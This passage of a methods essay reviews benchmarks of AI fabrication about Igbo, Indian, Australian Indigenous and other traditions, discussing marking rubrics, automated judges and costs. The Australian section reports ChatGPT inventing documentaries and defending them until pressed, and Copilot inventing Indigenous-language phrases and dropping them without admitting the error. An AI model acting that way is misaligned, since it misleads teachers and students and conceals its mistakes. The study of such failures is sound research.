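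However, it would be risky to say that models fabricated 93 per cent of the time. The marking guidelines define the four scores but not the error labels, so it isn't clear how the marker separated inventions from ordinary mistakes. Western defaults and customs borrowed from neighbouring peoples had their own labels, but an answer could have several labels and only the first counts towards the 93 per cent. The score for cultural accuracy doesn't separate inventions from mistakes either, because an answer gets zero whether it is wrong, fabricated or blank.

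There was also no label for abstention, and the instructions asked for an explanation without saying the model could answer "I don't know". In the trivia experiments by Kim and colleagues, adding a single line telling the model it could admit uncertainty removed most of the persistent confident mistakes. The same line might have lowered the 93 per cent considerably, and it would be easy to try.

Uzor and colleagues do not mention selecting questions that made models hallucinate, so this common source of inflation does not seem to affect their results. *HalluScore* (2026), an Arabic benchmark with 827 questions, kept the questions that consistently made models hallucinate, so its scores can't show how often models hallucinate on ordinary questions. The questions from Uzor and colleagues are hard because they ask about meaning and reasons, which a curious student would also ask about.

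### Missing knowledge or missing Igbo?

A wrong answer in Igbo could mean that the model doesn't know the custom or that it can't write the language. Asking the same questions in English helps separate the two. In English, the models wrote fluently and still got almost everything wrong, so poor Igbo can't be the main explanation.

Uzor and colleagues compared the English answers with answers to Igbo questions that came with English instructions. Cultural accuracy did not change significantly for six of the eight models, but language quality fell significantly for five. They conclude that the knowledge was already missing in English and that switching to Igbo adds a separate problem with fluency. This conclusion is reasonable, but most of the models scored so close to zero in English that they had little room to fall, so the lack of a significant drop is weak evidence that Igbo prompts do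 no further harm to accuracy.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, did better in Igbo than in English. Its average score for cultural accuracy, out of 2, was 0.24 in English, 0.58 when only the question was in Igbo, and 0.78 when the instructions were in Igbo too. It gave correct explanations for roughly 7 of the 59 questions in English and 23 entirely in Igbo. An English-only test would therefore have missed a good deal of what it had learned, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that "the models have not learned Igbo culture in any language". However, the marker could see which language each answer was in and may have been more generous to good Igbo, so a second marker should check this result before anyone relies on it.

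*The Masked Advantage* (2026) broadens this comparison. It tests models on questions in 14 languages and in English translation, some of which require local knowledge and some of which don't. If a model does worse in the local language on general questions but not on cultural ones, its cultural knowledge may be easier to access in that language, even if its overall score is lower.

When a model can barely write a language, its fabrication rate may be misleadingly low. The marker applied the label "model breakdown" to 17 answers in English and 158 entirely in Igbo. One 167-word answer was almost entirely the same word repeated. Such an answer contains no fabrication because it makes no specific claim about Igbo tradition. A report on a small language should therefore give the share of unintelligible answers separately.

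The wording of the instructions can also affect the result. Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0 per cent on the English multiple-choice questions and 91.6 per cent when only the question was in Igbo, but 46.1 per cent when the instructions were in Igbo too, so most of the drop came with the change in instructions. A linguist later found minor phrasing problems in the Igbo instructions, which the team kept so that others could repeat the experiment. In the open-ended questions, one line seems to tell the model not to forget to add extra words, while the English version forbids extra commentary. Differences between the English and all-Igbo answers may therefore not be due to language alone.

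Training a model on more text in a people's own language can improve its answers about their culture, at least if they are well documented. In *DaKultur* (2025), native Danish speakers accepted or rejected models' answers about Danish culture. Training on translated instructions was enough to make models answer in Danish, but added little cultural knowledge. A model trained on text originally written in Danish had more than twice the acceptance rate of the others, but still only 42 per cent. AfriqueQwen had no comparable advantage on CAB-Igbo, where it averaged 0.10 out of 2 for cultural accuracy, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o mini and 0.53 for Gemini.

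### One marker, two judgements

A single linguist marked all 1,415 scored answers, so nobody knows how far another Igbo speaker would agree. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to have two people mark the same 100 to 200 items. The linguist couldn't see the models' names, which protects against favouritism. But the guidelines required the linguist to choose the lower score when in doubt, which would noticeably lower the models' results if many answers were borderline.

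The rubric has four criteria, each scored from 0 to 2: cultural accuracy (which the paper calls "epistemic fidelity"), cultural depth ("representational richness"), language quality ("linguistic quality") and whether the answer suits the situation ("pragmatic proficiency"). Accuracy and depth received the same score on every answer. Uzor and colleagues argue that this is natural because detail built on a false premise isn't real depth. That explains why a wrong answer would get zero for both, but not why no accurate answer scored lower for depth, especially when the models had only two to four sentences. It is more likely that the linguist made one judgement and entered it under both criteria.

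The fourth criterion, whether an answer suits the situation, may not be independent either. For all eight models, its average is within 0.02 of the midpoint between the averages for accuracy and language. GPT-4o mini, for example, averages 0.062 for accuracy and 2.000 for language, which gives a midpoint of 1.031, and its average on the fourth criterion is 1.023. A fluent but wrong answer seems to have earned one point on this criterion, and a fluent, correct answer two. The published total out of 8 therefore appears to reflect two judgements, whether the answer is correct and whether it is well written. It is better to read the accuracy and language scores separately.

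The marker also gave a score of 1 to only 5 of the 354 answers from GPT-4o mini and Gemini, even though the rubric defines that score as "partially accurate or surface-level" and "shallow description" was the second most common error label in English. An answer can be both shallow and wrong, but a more lenient speaker could have given one point to many answers that received zero. A second marker would be needed to find out how much of the 93 per cent depends on this one person's standard.

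### Can a program do the marking?

Human marking is slow, so Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other seven models' answers. They compared its marks with the linguist's on 1,238 answers using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives some credit for near misses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Linguist's average (0–2) | Gemini's average (0–2) |
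|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 0.112 | 59.8% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Cultural depth | 0.100 | 59.9% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Language quality | 0.833 | 90.9% | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Suits the situation | 0.261 | 22.1% | 0.77 | 1.56 |

The automated judge, Gemini, was nearly ideal for marking language but nearly useless for culture, where its average mark was about ten times the linguist's. Kappa was low partly because the linguist gave at least 94 per cent of these answers zero for accuracy, which left little variation for a judge to match. But Gemini was also far more lenient, and it agreed with the linguist only 60 per cent of the time, when a program that gave every answer zero would have agreed at least 94 per cent of the time.

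Gemini's reliability as a judge depends partly on whether it had a reference answer, meaning a correct answer to compare with the reply. The paper includes twelve templates for questioning the models but not the judge's instructions, and it doesn't specify whether Gemini had a reference answer. Without one, Gemini had to rely on its own knowledge of Igbo culture, and it had correctly explained only 26 per cent of the same questions when it answered them itself. A judge that shares the other models' misconceptions will tend to accept them. With a reference answer, Gemini would mostly have had to compare two short texts, which language models do much better.

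Judges that had a reference answer, or worked on better-documented subjects, have done well. The SimpleQA researchers hardly ever disagreed with their judge, which had the reference answers. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a factual benchmark in Indian languages, also gives its judge a reference answer, and the judge only has to mark each response true or false. ul Islam and colleagues tested their judge on general knowledge and found it correct on 92 per cent of facts in short answers and 94 per cent in long ones.

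Better instructions can also bring a model's scores closer to those of human raters. *Nunchi-Bench* (2025) tested models on Korean superstitions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On one type of question, the judge initially matched human raters on 26 of 40 answers, or 65 per cent. After the researchers reviewed its mistakes and rewrote the instructions twice, it matched the human raters on 27 of 30, or 90 per cent. With only 30 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74 to 97 per cent, but agreement had clearly improved. GPT-4 Turbo may also have been more accurate about Korean superstition than Gemini was about Igbo proverbs.

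Even with a reference answer, a judge could wrongly accept a Yoruba custom because it resembles the correct Igbo one. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* avoided scoring short answers by similarity of meaning because a croissant for breakfast is similar to cake or bread but may be the wrong answer for a given culture.

CAB-Igbo therefore shows that one judge failed under unpublished instructions, but not that automated judges can't assess cultural accuracy. Every question already has a correct option, so the team could test this by giving the judge the correct options and having it mark the same 1,238 answers again. If agreement rose sharply, a community could write its answers once and let a program mark each new model. If it didn't, a community evaluator would have to read every new set of answers, which is a heavy demand on a people with only a few recognised experts. Automated marking would also mean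 giving the answers to whoever runs the judge, so it would suit only knowledge the community is willing to share.

### Tests about smaller peoples

About 30 million people speak Igbo. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of fabrication for the Sámi, Māori, Ainu or Quechua, or for any First Nation or Aboriginal people. It is unproven that models do even worse on peoples with less written material. They might instead abstain more often on names they have rarely seen, as some did with PhantomBench's invented festivals. All eight models in CAB-Igbo are well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026, and Gemini's lead over the rest suggests that scores could still rise a lot.

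Most tests that concern Indigenous peoples measure language. *Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas*, by Vasselli, Mp and colleagues, tests models on three tasks in 13 languages, including Bribri, Guarani and Nahuatl: identifying the language, filling gaps in Spanish sentences with the help of an Indigenous-language translation, and classifying grammatical features. *FormosanBench* (2025) covers Atayal, Amis and Paiwan, three Indigenous languages of Taiwan. Nahuatl interpreters helped with *El desempeño de la inteligencia artificial en el uso de lenguas indígenas*, an Inter-American Development Bank evaluation of how well AI tools use Indigenous languages. On CAB-Igbo, a model could be fluent and still get almost every custom wrong, so good results on these language tests would be weak evidence that a model doesn't invent traditions.

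Other benchmarks cover minority traditions but leave out much of what CAB-Igbo tests. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) includes a question on the role of the *machi* among the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina. A sociologist checked the questions for quality and relevance, but a language model generated them from Wikipedia articles, so they cover only what Wikipedia contains. *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025) uses case studies of local, mostly oral traditions among minorities in India. The model chooses between the dominant view and the local one, so the test can reveal a bias towards the majority but can't show whether the model would invent a custom.

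*Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026), a benchmark for Tibetan and other minority languages in China, includes open-ended questions about minority culture and scores the answers on factual accuracy and "Authenticity of Insider Perspective". The second criterion is risky because a model can learn to sound like a member of a community without knowing anything about it. For example, the invented Cree teacher Thomas Bear had an insider's biography, but his word lists were wrong.

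The closest published test of invention about Indigenous peoples comes from Brazil. Instituto Alana (2026), a non-profit organisation, asked seven AI services for five objects, instruments or buildings to show in a sixth-grade mathematics lesson. None of the 35 responses mentioned an object from Indigenous or African culture unprompted. When the request specified Indigenous or African history and culture, the services offered some examples, but with errors that included generalisations and invented objects, which a teacher could easily present to a class. Instituto Alana also found that the services had no notable safeguards to deal with these errors. The request was for "Indigenous" culture in general, so the result does not concern any particular people, and naming a few objects is a narrower task than explaining a custom.

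Two smaller tests involved members of the communities concerned. For *Mod-Guide* (2026), an expert on the Indigenous peoples of Bangladesh's Chittagong Hill Tracts read GPT-4's assessments of ten social media posts. One post told people who wanted the army out of the hills that they knew nothing. GPT-4 found nothing hurtful in it, and the expert said the model had ignored the communities' experience. Its assessments were less shallow when it could draw on text collected from the communities. The test was small and covered judgement about offensive speech rather than traditions. In New Zealand, Taiuru asked ChatGPT about Māui, whom schools had long presented as a troublemaker, and was surprised that it described him as an ancestor and culture hero. He also judged its answers on common misconceptions about Māori to be correct. These are among the most widely discussed questions about Māori,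 so correct answers to them are little evidence that ChatGPT knows the history of a single hapū.

Fijian speakers took part in a study closer to CAB-Igbo. For *CaLMQA*, Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) hired 29 native speakers to write 548 questions in twelve languages with little online text, including 75 in Fijian, 25 in Samoan and 10 in Tongan. Collecting answers as well would have cost too much, so they collected them only for Kirundi. Native speakers then marked three models' long answers in five languages, including Fijian. The Fijian speaker had no answer key, so they picked ten cultural questions they were confident they could answer. This is a sensible workaround, though it probably leaves out the most specialised knowledge.

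Across the five languages, markers rated answers to cultural questions lower than answers to general ones. Claude 3 Opus got the top rating on 56 per cent of general questions and 32 per cent of cultural ones. All 12 errors that markers described as wrong dates, names or events were in cultural answers, perhaps because those questions involve more dates and names. Because each language had only one marker, Arora and colleagues draw no conclusions about any single language. The study therefore gives no fabrication rate for Fijian traditions, and the models it tested date from 2024.

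The study does show what a small test would cost. Markers spent 20 to 40 minutes reading three answers to each question and earned $7.50 per question. Pay for 20 questions and for reading the guidelines came to $158 per language. At the same rate, a community evaluator could mark three models' answers to 30 questions in 10 to 20 hours, for about $225. Marking as many answers as CAB-Igbo's linguist did would take 157 to 315 hours, although CAB-Igbo's answers are shorter and should take less time.

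A test with 30 questions would give only a rough estimate. If a model invented answers to 15 of them, its true rate could plausibly be from 33 to 67 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that invents half its answers from one that rarely does, but not to rank two similar models. A second evaluator would double the cost but would probably improve the test more than another 30 questions would, since CAB-Igbo's greatest weakness is that nobody knows whether a second Igbo speaker would have given the same marks.

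## How can a long answer be marked when there is no single correct one?

The linguist who marked CAB-Igbo's explanations looked for one correct answer in each. A request like "describe a wedding in this town" has no single correct answer. Two good descriptions may share almost no details, and an accurate one may include something that outsiders are not supposed to know. A marker can still use criteria, such as a list of faults to look for, if people who know the tradition have helped decide what goes on the list. Researchers have tried this with stories set in India, lesson plans for Australian schools, and health advice in three Indian languages.

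### Faults that local readers noticed

*TALES* began by asking people what was wrong with stories about their own part of India. GPT-4 wrote the stories, in English, about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life. Nine people discussed the stories in groups of three. Another 15 worked alone, highlighting whatever seemed wrong and explaining why. The researchers sorted the comments into 18 codes, then merged these into seven kinds of misrepresentation.

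| Kind | Example from the stories |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears the *mundavalya*, jewellery that only the bride and groom wear |
| Unlikely scenario | The whole city of Pune is abuzz over one wedding |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee |
| Oversimplification | The decorative art at a Kolkata wedding is called *rangoli*, a pan-Indian term, instead of *alpana* |
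| Factual error | A character visits a market in Guntur that does not exist |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt has the title *phuphaji*, which belongs to the husband of a father's sister |
| Logical error | The priest at a Hindu temple is called Father Thomas |

Only some of these faults are fabrications. The market in Guntur is one. Another is Kashi Yatra, a ritual that a story attributed to a community that doesn't practise it. These count as faults even in fiction, because readers expect a story's hero to be made up but its wedding customs to be real. The line about filter coffee is a stereotype rather than a fabrication, because many South Indians do drink it. The list separates these kinds of fault, which makes it an improvement on right-or-wrong marking.

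The list of seven kinds of fault is less certain to suit a small ethnic group. The participants all read English and came from one academic institution, and their average age was about 24. Ritual specialists or elders might have named other faults. None of the seven covers a true detail that the model should not have revealed, perhaps because the researchers asked about inaccuracies and misrepresentations, and because festivals and weddings are mostly public.

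### What the 88 per cent includes

For the main study, 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages each read five stories of about 1,000 words set in their own place. Six models wrote the stories, in English and 13 Indian languages. The annotators highlighted 2,925 misrepresentations in the 540 stories, or 5.4 per story, and 88 per cent of the stories had at least one.

A story needed only one spelling mistake to count towards the 88 per cent, so that figure is not a fabrication rate. The English stories averaged 0.8 cultural inaccuracies each, so at most about 80 per cent of them contained one. If the inaccuracies were scattered at random, the share would be about 55 per cent. Factual errors, some of which are also fabrications, would add to this.

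Comparing languages shows why each kind of error needs a separate count. Misrepresentations were 56 per cent more common in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil than in English, and four times as common in nine languages with less text available, such as Odia and Sindhi. But most of the misrepresentations in these languages were linguistic errors. Cultural inaccuracies were rarer than in English, at 0.7 per story in the first group and 0.4 in the second, compared with 0.8 in English.

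The researchers attribute the fall to the stories in Indian languages mentioning fewer culturally specific items, such as dishes, garments and rituals. This can be only part of the reason, because the median number of items was just 11 lower in the second group, while the average across all models was about 69 per story. That drop is much too small to halve the inaccuracies. Annotators faced with broken sentences may also have paid less attention to the customs in them, though this is a guess. The totals don't show that models invent more customs when they write in Odia. Even the languages in the second group are large compared with those of most Indigenous peoples, and Telugu and Marathi each have tens of millions of speakers.

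The results by region are more relevant to small communities. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants had about one more misrepresentation each than stories set in cities of a million or more, and the increase was largest for cultural inaccuracies and factual errors. Five of the six models, all but Aya 32B, showed this pattern. But the difference was small, and different people marked the stories about different places, so some of it could come from stricter annotators in the smaller towns.

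### Rewarding vagueness

Llama 3.3 had the fewest misrepresentations per story, but it also wrote the vaguest stories.

| Model | Misrepresentations per story | Culturally specific items per story | Items misrepresented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9 |
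| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4 |

Llama has the fewest errors by raw count but ranks fourth on the share of items it got wrong, where Gemini is clearly best. An answer that says "they performed the traditional rites" avoids giving specifics without saying that it is leaving them out, and a test that only counts errors will reward it. The *TALES* participants were dissatisfied with bland stories as well as wrong ones. A test of long answers should therefore report how many specific claims each answer makes and what share of them are false. GPT-4 picked out the items for this table, so the percentages depend partly on what it identified as cultural. A community evaluator would probably find items it missed.

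A count also gives every error the same weight, so a misspelt college and an invented ritual each add one to the total. Annotators rated each story from 1 to 5 for relatability, and the correlation between this rating and the number of misrepresentations was only −0.27. Readers evidently cared about things the count doesn't capture, which may include how serious each error is.

### Right in a quiz, wrong in a story

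To test whether the models' errors about customs came from missing knowledge, the researchers had GPT-4.1 turn the highlighted errors into questions that made sense without the story, and 61 people checked and corrected the results. In one story, the statue of Paona Brajabashi stood at the Polo Ground. The annotator had commented that it is at the Khongjom War Memorial, so the question was where in Manipur the statue stands. The final set has 568 questions in English and 1,115 in Indian languages. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, first for all the questions and then for those made from errors in its own stories.

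| Model | English, all | English, own errors | Indian languages, all | Indian languages, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2 | 86.7 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 62.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72.2 | 71.2 | 57.6 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 58.1 | 61.7 |
| Aya 32B | 69.4 | 72.2 | 41.0 | 36.5 |

On average, models correctly answered 76 per cent of the English questions about things they had got wrong in their own stories, compared with 77 per cent of the whole set. In the Indian languages, both figures were 60 per cent. This suggests that the errors did not come mainly from a lack of knowledge, since models would then have done clearly worse on questions about their own errors. Gemini is a partial exception, because it did 8 points worse on those questions in English.

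These figures probably overstate what the models know. In English, 43 per cent of the questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, so a model has a fair chance of guessing correctly. Some questions also give away part of the answer. One asks which of three Odia dishes people don't usually serve at wedding feasts, which reveals that one of them doesn't belong, the very thing the model had missed in the story. Others ask which of two sentences contains a cliché, which hardly tests knowledge of a custom.

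The gap is still too large to ignore, and ul Islam and colleagues found a similar gap with general knowledge. A model that passes a quiz about a people's public customs may get those customs wrong when a teacher asks it for a story. It might help to split the story into claims and ask the model about each separately, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies. But this could catch only errors about facts the model has learned, and it would be least useful for unwritten traditions.

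### Lesson plans for Australian schools

Australian teachers must include Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures in their lessons, and many feel unprepared. Scott Alterator and two colleagues at La Trobe University, with Clare Southerton of Monash University, tested what happens when such a teacher uses ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Their paper, *Re-authorising Colonialism or re-authorising Indigenous perspectives*, appeared in a special issue of the *British Journal of Sociology of Education*, according to La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history*. They also described the test in The Point.

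The researchers made their prompts gradually more complex, to imitate teachers with different levels of knowledge about Indigenous protocols. In one, they asked for a Welcome to Country, a ceremony in which an elder welcomes people to the land. Other people can give an Acknowledgement of Country instead, which should be personal. ChatGPT called the request "wonderful" and gave guidance for an Acknowledgement, but still called it a Welcome. Copilot explained the difference correctly, but added unrequested phrases in an Indigenous language, using words that don't exist. When the researchers challenged it, Copilot removed the phrases, but its reply didn't mention any error.

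The researchers also asked for a lesson on Indigenous Australians' experiences in the Second World War. ChatGPT listed documentaries that don't exist, with titles pieced together from real but unrelated ones. When questioned, it gave detailed strategies for finding them, and the researchers had to probe persistently before it replied that they weren't real. One of the models kept recommending a real, well-known book that has nothing to do with the war. The book is about the Stolen Generations, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children whom Australian authorities took from their families.

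The Point's article gives examples but no totals. It leaves out how many prompts the researchers used and how many people judged the replies, so readers can't use it to work out a fabrication rate or compare the two products. *TALES* does report counts for its errors. The Australian examples do show how a model behaves when a user doubts it, which marking a single reply would miss. A test could easily include a fixed follow-up question, such as "Are you sure these exist?", and record separately whether the model corrects itself, repeats the claim or drops it without comment.

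### Marking against a guide for choosing books

The researchers judged the replies against two frameworks for teachers. One is the *Guide to evaluating and selecting education resources* (2022), which draws on the code of ethics of its publisher, the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS). The other, YARNS, is a tool for choosing curriculum materials that represent Indigenous knowledge and perspectives. Indigenous authors wrote or helped to write both. The frameworks cover who wrote a resource, whose knowledge it uses and whether it credits them, and whether it treats and represents people sensitively.

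Both products consistently failed to meet basic requirements for attribution, acknowledge the people who hold the knowledge, or respect its cultural context. La Trobe University also reports that the tools often separate Indigenous knowledge from its authors and custodians.

AIATSIS published its guide in October 2022, a month before the launch of ChatGPT, and a teacher can use it to find out who wrote a book and on whose authority. A chatbot's lesson plan has no author in that sense, so it is likely to fail the questions about authorship even if every sentence in it is true. Consistent failure is good evidence that teachers shouldn't use the output as it stands, but it is weak evidence about how much of the content the model invented and can't show whether one model is better than another.

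The questions about attribution would be more informative if a test gave models a way to pass them. A reply could pass by naming the people whose knowledge it draws on and directing the teacher to a resource they wrote. A marker could then check whether the resource exists, and a reply with invented documentaries would fail specifically because they don't exist.

The guide is also intended for teachers rather than community evaluators. The Australian Human Rights Commission's summary of the same title describes it as helping non-Indigenous educators reflect critically on history and its effects on their teaching, so that resources don't harm Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander students. A conscientious teacher can use it to notice that a lesson plan credits nobody, but probably wouldn't recognise Copilot's phrases as gibberish without knowing the language.

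The frameworks cover faults that a fact-checker would not catch. One lesson plan had students write as an Indigenous person during the war and "emphasise empathy". This instruction makes no factual claim, but the researchers warn that it could easily produce racist portrayals and hurt Indigenous students in the class. ChatGPT's physics lesson proposed comparing Indigenous perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight", which implies that Indigenous knowledge is the opposite of science. *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation* also found that AI-generated text was superficial and culturally insensitive, and tended to treat First Nations identities as all alike.

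### False statements and broken protocols

A protocol is a community's rule about who may share something, and how. A reply can break a protocol without containing a false statement, so a test needs separate marks for accuracy and for following protocol. Three of the cases below come from the Australian test, and the one about a Hopi ceremony is hypothetical.

| | Protocol respected | Protocol broken |
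|---|---|---|
| **No false statement** | Copilot explains how a Welcome differs from an Acknowledgement | A model accurately describes a ceremony that only members of one Hopi religious society may know in full |
| **False statement** | ChatGPT recommends documentaries that don't exist | Copilot puts invented language phrases into an Acknowledgement |

Suppose a community evaluator reads 30 replies. Six only make a false statement about the tradition, four only break a protocol, and three do both. The fabrication rate is 9 out of 30 (30 per cent), counting any abstentions among the 30, and the protocol breach rate is 7 out of 30 (23 per cent). A single "unacceptable" mark would give 13 out of 30 (43 per cent) and wouldn't show a developer which problem to fix. More training text about the community could well reduce the false statements, but it could also give the model more restricted knowledge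 to repeat.

In one of the *TALES* stories, stalls sell chicken tikka near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, where selling meat would violate religious custom. This counts as a false statement because it misrepresents what happens near the temple. Although the story describes a breach of custom, it does not commit one itself, since it reveals nothing that should have been withheld.

Breaches may be easier to mark than falsehoods, because the rule is often public even when the knowledge it protects is not. A marker who knows no Aboriginal language can still see that ChatGPT called an Acknowledgement a Welcome. A marker who knows from the Hopi Cultural Preservation Office's public statements that the details of a ritual are restricted could mark a detailed account of it as a breach without learning whether the account is true. The evaluator should leave the mark for falsehood blank in such cases,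 because filling it in would confirm or correct the account. The evaluator should also exclude these replies from the denominator of the fabrication rate and report how many there were.

The best reply to a question about restricted knowledge is usually to decline to answer and explain whom to ask. This reply would score poorly on many ordinary rubrics, which give marks for completeness and helpfulness, so the criteria for these questions have to change before marking starts.

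### A health test without an answer key

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a test of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Its procedure is useful here because it gives different jobs to organisations with little time and to ordinary users with more, although the test doesn't measure invented traditions.

The researchers first interviewed representatives of five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health with local communities. Four of the organisations had already deployed chatbots. The team used the interviews to draw up eight broad topics, including maternal health and care for older relatives, plus a category for everything else. Fifteen paid data workers, five for each language, then wrote questions on these topics that they might put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. An outsider with a medical textbook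 would be unlikely to think of some of these questions. One worker had heard from a friend that women who often wear jeans, especially at night, are less likely to have children, and asked if this was true. Another asked whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue fever.

The data workers wrote 810 questions from scratch and adapted another 780 from the organisations' chatbot logs. Three models answered the 810 new questions. The researchers decided against writing reference answers because this would take a great deal of expert time and many of the answers depend on the person's circumstances. Instead, 23 data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each reply "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on whether it was clear, helpful, seemingly accurate, and complete without being wordy. They recorded a voice note to explain each rating. They also compared replies in pairs and chose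 the one they preferred.

| | Indian stories | Australian lesson plans | Indian health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topics and wrote the prompts | Researchers | Researchers, imitating teachers | Topics from five organisations, questions by 15 data workers |
| Where the criteria came from | Comments by 24 participants, which researchers grouped | Frameworks by or with Indigenous authors | Interviews with the organisations, which researchers summarised |
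| Who marked | 108 local annotators | Researchers | 23 data workers |
| What came out | Counts of errors | Examples | Ratings and preferences |

Samiksha gave community members the most influence over the questions, and *TALES* gave them more influence over the criteria. Samiksha's four criteria are general enough to appear in almost any chatbot test, although the organisations helped to shape them. The list of faults in *TALES* is more distinctive because the researchers started from what readers disliked in particular sentences. A test of a small community's traditions could sensibly combine both approaches, with members writing the questions and then building the criteria from their complaints about a first batch of replies.

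The accuracy criterion would need the most change. Under it, markers use general knowledge to judge whether the information seems trustworthy and factually correct. This is a fair way to measure a user's impression, but fluent inventions are dangerous because they seem correct. For an answer about a Hopi ceremony, a community member with the right knowledge has to mark accuracy, even if other members can mark everything else.

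### Letting a program apply the criteria

Hamna and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rate the same replies on the same criteria. Both models gave nearly everything close to the top score, while people's ratings were lower and varied much more. People and the two models still produced broadly similar overall rankings, with Qwen 3 first and Llama 3.1 last. When choosing between pairs of replies, however, people preferred Qwen 3 overall and GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M gave its highest win rate to Qwen 3 rather than to itself. CAB-Igbo's automated judge also scored replies too leniently.

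The judges were of little use for scoring individual replies. Their average scores had a correlation of about 0.13 with people's scores, while the two judges had a correlation of 0.40 with each other. For accuracy alone, the correlation with people's scores was 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Sarvam-M. Two automated judges can therefore agree with each other and still differ widely from people, so a second judge is a poor substitute for a human check.

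Inconsistent human ratings could explain some of this, but probably not much. If a judge measured the true quality of every reply perfectly, its correlation with people's ratings would be

r = √R

where R is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same replies. For r to be only 0.13, R would have to be 0.13², or 0.017, so two people would agree hardly better than chance. That is possible for a vague criterion such as helpfulness, but it would be a remarkably bad result for all four together. The judges' habit of giving almost everything top marks also lowers the correlation, and is itself a good reason not to rely on them.

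### When raters disagree

In *TALES*, only one annotator marked each story, so nobody knows how often a second person from the same town would have highlighted the same sentences. The researchers also chose not to calculate agreement when they built their list of faults. They argue that judging cultural representation is inherently subjective, and they settled differences through discussion. This approach is common in qualitative research and reasonable for deciding what kinds of fault exist. It works less well for counting faults, because a model's score could depend on whom the researchers hired.

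When people checked the quiz questions, pairs of checkers agreed on whether the expected answer was correct for 82 per cent of the questions, and on whether there was only one right answer for 68.5 per cent. The second figure could be little better than chance, because two people who each said "yes" to 80 per cent of questions at random would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Native speakers may be fairly good at telling whether an answer is acceptable but much less sure that no other answer would be. Open-ended marking doesn't require them to make the second judgement.

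When two raters disagree about a tradition, averaging their marks is often a mistake. If one clan recognises a custom and another doesn't, the average is "half fabricated", which is wrong for both clans. It is better to record each rater's reason, as *TALES* did with written comments and Samiksha did with voice notes, and then check whether the raters are describing different local customs.

A stricter rule is to count a claim as fabricated only if two raters independently reject it. Suppose each rater wrongly rejects 20 per cent of genuine local variants and correctly rejects 90 per cent of inventions. Requiring both to reject a claim lowers the share of genuine variants rejected to 4 per cent, but it also lowers the share of inventions detected to 81 per cent. Real raters' mistakes won't be fully independent, especially if the raters come from the same family, so the rule would protect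 fewer genuine variants than this. I still think the trade-off is worthwhile for a people with many local variants.

### What the marking costs

*TALES* paid each annotator 1,000 rupees for two hours' work, a total of 108,000 rupees (roughly 1,200 US dollars) for all 540 stories. *Samiksha* paid 10 rupees for each question written or adapted and 20 rupees for each reply rated, so having one person rate each of the 2,430 replies would cost 48,600 rupees, or about 550 dollars. These figures exclude the researchers' time, recruitment and training, and wages elsewhere may be many times higher.

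The five civil-society organisations received no payment. They were willing to join a few hour-long sessions but had little capacity to apply detailed rubrics to replies, so the data workers did most of the marking. Elders and other recognised experts in a small community are likely to have similarly limited capacity because of the many other demands on their time.

Such a community could run out of expert time before it runs out of money. The *TALES* annotators had about 24 minutes for each story. At that pace, one person would need 36 hours to read 30 long answers from each of three models, and having two people read every answer would take 72 hours in total. If other members of the community read the answers first and passed on only the claims they doubted or couldn't judge, the experts might need just a few sessions. The experts should also check a sample of the claims that the first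 readers accepted, because those readers are most likely to miss convincing inventions.

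## Who has the right to decide how a community's knowledge is used in a test?

When elders write questions and mark answers for a test, they create a dataset. By default, whoever holds the copyright or wrote the contract, often a university or a company, decides who may keep, copy and publish it. Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, their lands and their knowledge. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong form of this claim, in which data fall under the laws of the people they concern, not those of the state where they are stored.

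### Four statements of the claim

| Statement | Who wrote it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| OCAP (1998) | The First Nations committee in charge of a health survey in Canada | Ownership, control, access and possession |
| Māori data sovereignty principles (2018) | Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network | Māori authority over Māori data, with duties to the people the data concern |
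| CARE (2019) | An international group of Indigenous data networks | Collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics |
| SODA (2024) | The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in four countries | Sámi ownership and control of research data, used for collective benefit |

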